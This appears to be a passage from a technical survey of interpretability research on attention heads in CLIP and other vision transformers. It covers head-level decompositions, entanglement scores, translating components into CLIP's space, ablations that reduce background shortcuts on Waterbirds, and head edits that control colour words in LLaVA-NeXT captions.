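Maiorca repeated the comparison in OpenAI's CLIP, BLIP (also trained on images with text), DINOv2 and a plain ViT trained on labels. The encoders rank the datasets by similarity to ImageNet in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.97. This figure averages over all the heads in each model, so it shows only that the models agree on which datasets are unlike ImageNet. They could agree on this without having any heads in common.

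The thesis also compares two estimates of how many dimensions a head's output has. The first counts the principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance. The second, TwoNN, also works when the outputs lie on a curved shape. If they lay on a circle, PCA would count two dimensions but TwoNN would estimate about one, because one number is enough to give a position on the circle. In all five encoders, the PCA count keeps rising through the network, while the TwoNN estimate rises in the first half and falls towards the end. The outputs of late heads are therefore more curved than those of early ones, whether or not the model learned from text. In all of these models, a short list of fixed directions describes a late head only roughly.

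ResiDual, a learned edit, relies on directions found on one dataset being usable on others. Basile and colleagues computed each head's principal components on ImageNet, then learned a weight for each component on each of ten datasets. On OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, ResiDual averaged 91% accuracy with 13,200 learned parameters per dataset. A full linear map of the image vector also reached 91%, but needed 590,000. On a dataset of house numbers, ResiDual reached 85%, compared with 75% for the linear map.

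The ImageNet directions were good enough for digits, textures and satellite images when labelled examples were used to learn which ones to strengthen or weaken. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the directions covered 90% of each head's variance on ImageNet and so left out little of what a head can produce. The learned weights then adapted them to the new datasets.

### Choosing heads for a task in two models

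Basile and colleagues also tested whether a few heads are enough for a given task. They kept 5% of the heads, about 19 of 384, and set everything else in the image vector to zero. They chose the heads with Balasubramanian and colleagues' scoring function, using the class names as its texts, which required no labelled pictures. The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets in per cent.

| Terms kept | BLIP | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 |
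|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 70 |
| All heads, nothing else | 53 | 62 |
| 5% of heads, chosen by class names | 60 | 73 |
| 5% of heads, at random | 28 | 33 |

The same procedure picked useful heads in both models. For handwritten digits, OpenCLIP's accuracy rose from 54% with the whole vector to 84% with the chosen heads. For scenes it fell from 74% to 69%, so some tasks depend on more of the network than others. The random heads used for comparison came from all layers, so they are a weak control.

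### The same kinds of head in other CLIP models

The position of a head doesn't carry over between models, because each model has its own layers and training run. The colour head is L22.H11 in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 and L11.H7 in OpenAI's ViT-B/16. But the same kinds of head seem to recur. *From Weights to Concepts* also checked its analysis of head weights on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, and describes the specialised roles as universal at the level of heads. The work on written words found letter-reading heads in all five of its CLIP models.

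In 2024, Madasu and colleagues measured how often heads share a role. Their entanglement score is the average frequency with which heads have the same label, and it is 0 if every head has its own label. The higher the score, the harder it is to tie a concept to one head. The table also gives the share of heads for which at least three of the five texts fitted the label.

| Model | Training data | Entanglement score | Heads with a fitting label |
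|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 44% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 15% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 35% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 17% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 45% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 56% |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are easier to interpret. They also describe OpenAI's large model as more entangled than its smaller ones, but their scores show that it is less entangled.

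The evidence for the trend is weak. Each entanglement score equals a whole number of heads divided by the total in the last four layers, which is 48 in the base models and 64 in the large ones. The base models' scores correspond to 21 to 26 heads, and the large models' scores to 22 and 23. The large models score lower mainly because they have 16 more heads in those layers. Relabelling one head changes a base model's score by about 0.02, so relabelling a few would erase some of the differences.

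The score also depends on how broad the labels are. If ChatGPT had labeled both a "Cities" head and a "Landscapes" head "Locations", the score would have gone up without any change to the model. In the two base models trained on open data, about five out of six labels didn't fit their texts, and a shared label means little if it is wrong for both heads.

The OpenAI and LAION versions of ViT-B/16 have the same architecture, but 35% of the heads had a fitting label in the OpenAI version and 17% in the LAION version. Training data and procedure therefore seem to affect how easily the heads can be labeled. This matters when choosing a CLIP model to edit, because an editing method that works on one ViT-B/16 may have fewer usable heads in another.

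### CLIP-style models with a different design

Some image-text models combine their patches in a way that changes the arithmetic. SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model from Google, has no class token. After the last layer, a learned vector called a probe attends to the patch tokens, and an MLP block processes the result. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* adapts three methods for making heatmaps to this design by letting the probe take over the role of the class token. To adapt MaskCLIP, for instance, it gives a single patch i all of the probe's attention and computes

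uᵢ = W_O W_V hᵢ, eᵢ = uᵢ + MLP(LN(uᵢ))

where hᵢ is the patch token's final state and the matrices W_V and W_O belong to the probe's attention. The vector eᵢ can then be compared with a text.

Each vector eᵢ is what the image vector would be if the probe attended to only one patch. Unlike the patch contributions in CLIP, these vectors don't add up to a part of the image vector, because the last MLP block is nonlinear and normally acts on all the patches together.

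The same design affects the search for heads, because a head inside SigLIP 2's encoder can reach the image vector only through the probe. It therefore has no direct effect of the kind TextSpan describes. One would have to trace each head through the probe's attention, much as the second-order method traces neurons through later heads, and then account for the final MLP block. The heatmap methods avoid this problem because they don't attribute contributions to individual heads.

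The search does work on CLIP models built on a ResNet, which also end with an attention layer that pools the image, when its unit is a neuron and a head together instead of a head alone. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman paired every neuron with every head of this layer and traced each pair's contribution. They found that a single direction in the space that images and text share approximates a pair well, and that only a small share of the pairs contribute much. A pair can be more specific to one concept than the whole neuron is, though some pairs still mix several concepts. When used for segmentation without any training, the pairs outperformed earlier methods for these models.

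### Models without a text encoder

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, so there are no text embeddings to compare a head's output with. Balasubramanian and colleagues used a two-step method to work around this in five such models. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT were trained on ImageNet with labels, DINO on ImageNet without labels, and DINOv2 on a much larger unlabeled collection.

The first step, RepDecompose, automates the decomposition, because deriving the sum by hand for every design is slow. Swin and MaxViT, for example, attend within windows or grids and merge patches along the way. RepDecompose works backwards from the model's output through the recorded operations, splitting the result into parts at linear operations and stopping at nonlinear ones. If the output is W(a + g(b)), with g nonlinear, it returns W a and W g(b). Balasubramanian and colleagues had it stop at heads and MLP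 blocks and count only direct effects.

The second step, CompAlign, translates each part into CLIP's space. It learns one linear map fᵢ for each component, so that the translated contributions cᵢ add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. It doesn't need labelled images.

Many sets of maps could achieve that sum, and some would change what a component appears to do. Suppose a head's output varies by 3 along a direction for shape and by 1 along a direction for texture. A map that stretched texture fivefold would turn a shape head into a texture head. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require that a longer vector never becomes shorter than one that was shorter before, whether the two come from the same component or different ones. They prove that every map must then satisfy fᵢᵀfᵢ = k I with the same constant k. That is, each map may rotate or reflect a component's output and rescale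 it, but the scale has to be the same for all components. The training loss enforces this approximately:

loss = average of [1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), z)] + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

Here z is CLIP's vector for the picture, and λ sets how strictly the maps must preserve lengths.

DeiT's classifier has a vector for every ImageNet class, which makes it possible to check the result. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on DeiT's components with these vectors and treated the ten classes it picked as the correct description. They then translated the components into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan with CLIP's text vectors for the same classes, and counted the exact matches.

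| Maps | Share of classes that match |
|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.080 |
| One map per component, lengths not preserved | 0.155 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 |

On average, fewer than two of the ten classes matched. Picking ten of 1,000 classes at random would give a match rate of 0.01, so the translation preserves some information, but the resulting list of texts is a poor guide to an individual component. In one example, DeiT's own vectors described a component using furnishings and interiors, such as a wardrobe, a medicine cabinet, a bathtub and a dining table. After translation, the list still included the bathtub and the dining table, but also a snorkel, a red wolf and a Norwich terrier.

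Exact matching is strict, since it counts a filing cabinet in place of a wardrobe as a miss. The picture searches, such as the one with the leopard-print handbag, also support the method. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the translation only to choose the components, then searched with those components' original outputs, so the translation hadn't added the specialisation.

### Features spread over many components

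The original work on CLIP could concentrate on the last four layers because the others had little direct effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether this held in all six encoders by mean-ablating layers one after another, starting from the last. ImageNet accuracy dropped to zero after a few layers in CLIP and DINOv2, but in the four models trained on ImageNet it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were ablated. Ablating MaxViT's last four layers reduced its accuracy very little.

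The study concludes that models trained on ImageNet encode useful features redundantly across layers. A search restricted to the last four layers would therefore miss much of what these models use. DINO and DINOv2 both learned without labels but fell into different groups, so the difference follows the training data rather than the method. The study covered 65 components in 10 layers for DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, but 134 components in 12 layers for Swin and 156 in 20 layers for MaxViT.

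Many components also encoded the same feature, so the study ranks components for each feature instead of labelling them. Balasubramanian and colleagues checked this ranking against a second one, based on how closely each component's similarity to texts such as "forest" followed CLIP's similarity to the same texts. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.68 for DeiT to 0.85 for MaxViT. Agreement was highest for locations and animals in every model, and lowest for texture in DeiT (0.56) and shape in DINOv2 (0.51). Both rankings use the translated outputs, so comparing them can't detect errors in the translation.

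### Waterbirds in six encoders

Balasubramanian and colleagues used the ranking to reduce background shortcuts. In each model, they mean-ablated the ten components whose scores for location were highest relative to their scores for birds. They also rebuilt Waterbirds without the background photographs that already contained birds. The gap in the table is the average accuracy on the two groups with matching backgrounds minus the average on the two with misleading backgrounds, in percentage points.

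| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 50.7 → 74.4 | 41.4 → 9.1 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 22.8 → 12.5 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 16.8 → 2.3 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 2.8 → 1.4 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 12.8 → 9.5 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 17.8 → 12.9 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every model, including DeiT, where labels rarely matched. This suggests that an edit can work even when the descriptions of individual components are unreliable, because choosing ten components for a broad feature requires less precision than naming each one correctly.

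The gap narrowed by about three quarters or more in CLIP and DINO but by only about a quarter in Swin and MaxViT. This difference would be expected if Swin and MaxViT spread location over more components. But ten components are also a smaller share of 134 or 156 than of 65, so ablating more of them might have helped. In CLIP, part of the narrowing came from a ten-point drop in average accuracy on the matching backgrounds. Balasubramanian and colleagues report no ablation of random components in this experiment, so some of the gains could come from removing almost any components, as happened with CLIP in 2023.

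Heatmaps made from the patches' contributions also worked outside CLIP. On ImageNet-Segmentation, they marked 77.2% of pixels correctly in DeiT and 75.8% in DINO, while Chefer's method marked 73.1% correctly in both. In Swin, they marked 71.4% correctly, compared with 59.7% for Grad-CAM.

### Heads in models that write about pictures

A similar search works in models that generate text. Basile and colleagues applied Head Pursuit to the heads of LLaVA-NeXT's language model, so their results concern the part that writes the answer, not the CLIP-style encoder. They replaced CLIP's text vectors with the vocabulary from which the model picks its next word.

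Editing about 1% of the heads was enough to change the output. Reversing the sign of the output of the 16 heads that scored highest for colour made colour words almost disappear from captions. For example, a dachshund in a pink sweater became a dachshund in a sweater. The captions kept over 80% of their original score for agreement with captions written by people. Multiplying the output of 32 such heads by five raised the number of colour words by more than 60%. Random heads from the same layers served as a control. The same approach worked for words about sentiment and quantity, and the trends were similar in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

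They also tested whether the heads that matter for one dataset matter for another. They chose 16 heads for each of six classification datasets, reversed them, and measured accuracy on all six. Handwritten digits and house numbers shared many heads, as did two sets of aerial and satellite images. Reversing the heads chosen for one dataset lowered accuracy most on similar datasets. Reversing the heads chosen for digits also lowered accuracy on traffic signs, many of which have numbers on them. In these tests, heads chosen for one dataset also mattered on another when both tasks used the same concept, even if the pictures looked quite different.

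The experiments don't show whether the colour heads help the model detect colour or only describe it in words. One way to test this would be to have the model sort pictures by colour without using colour words.
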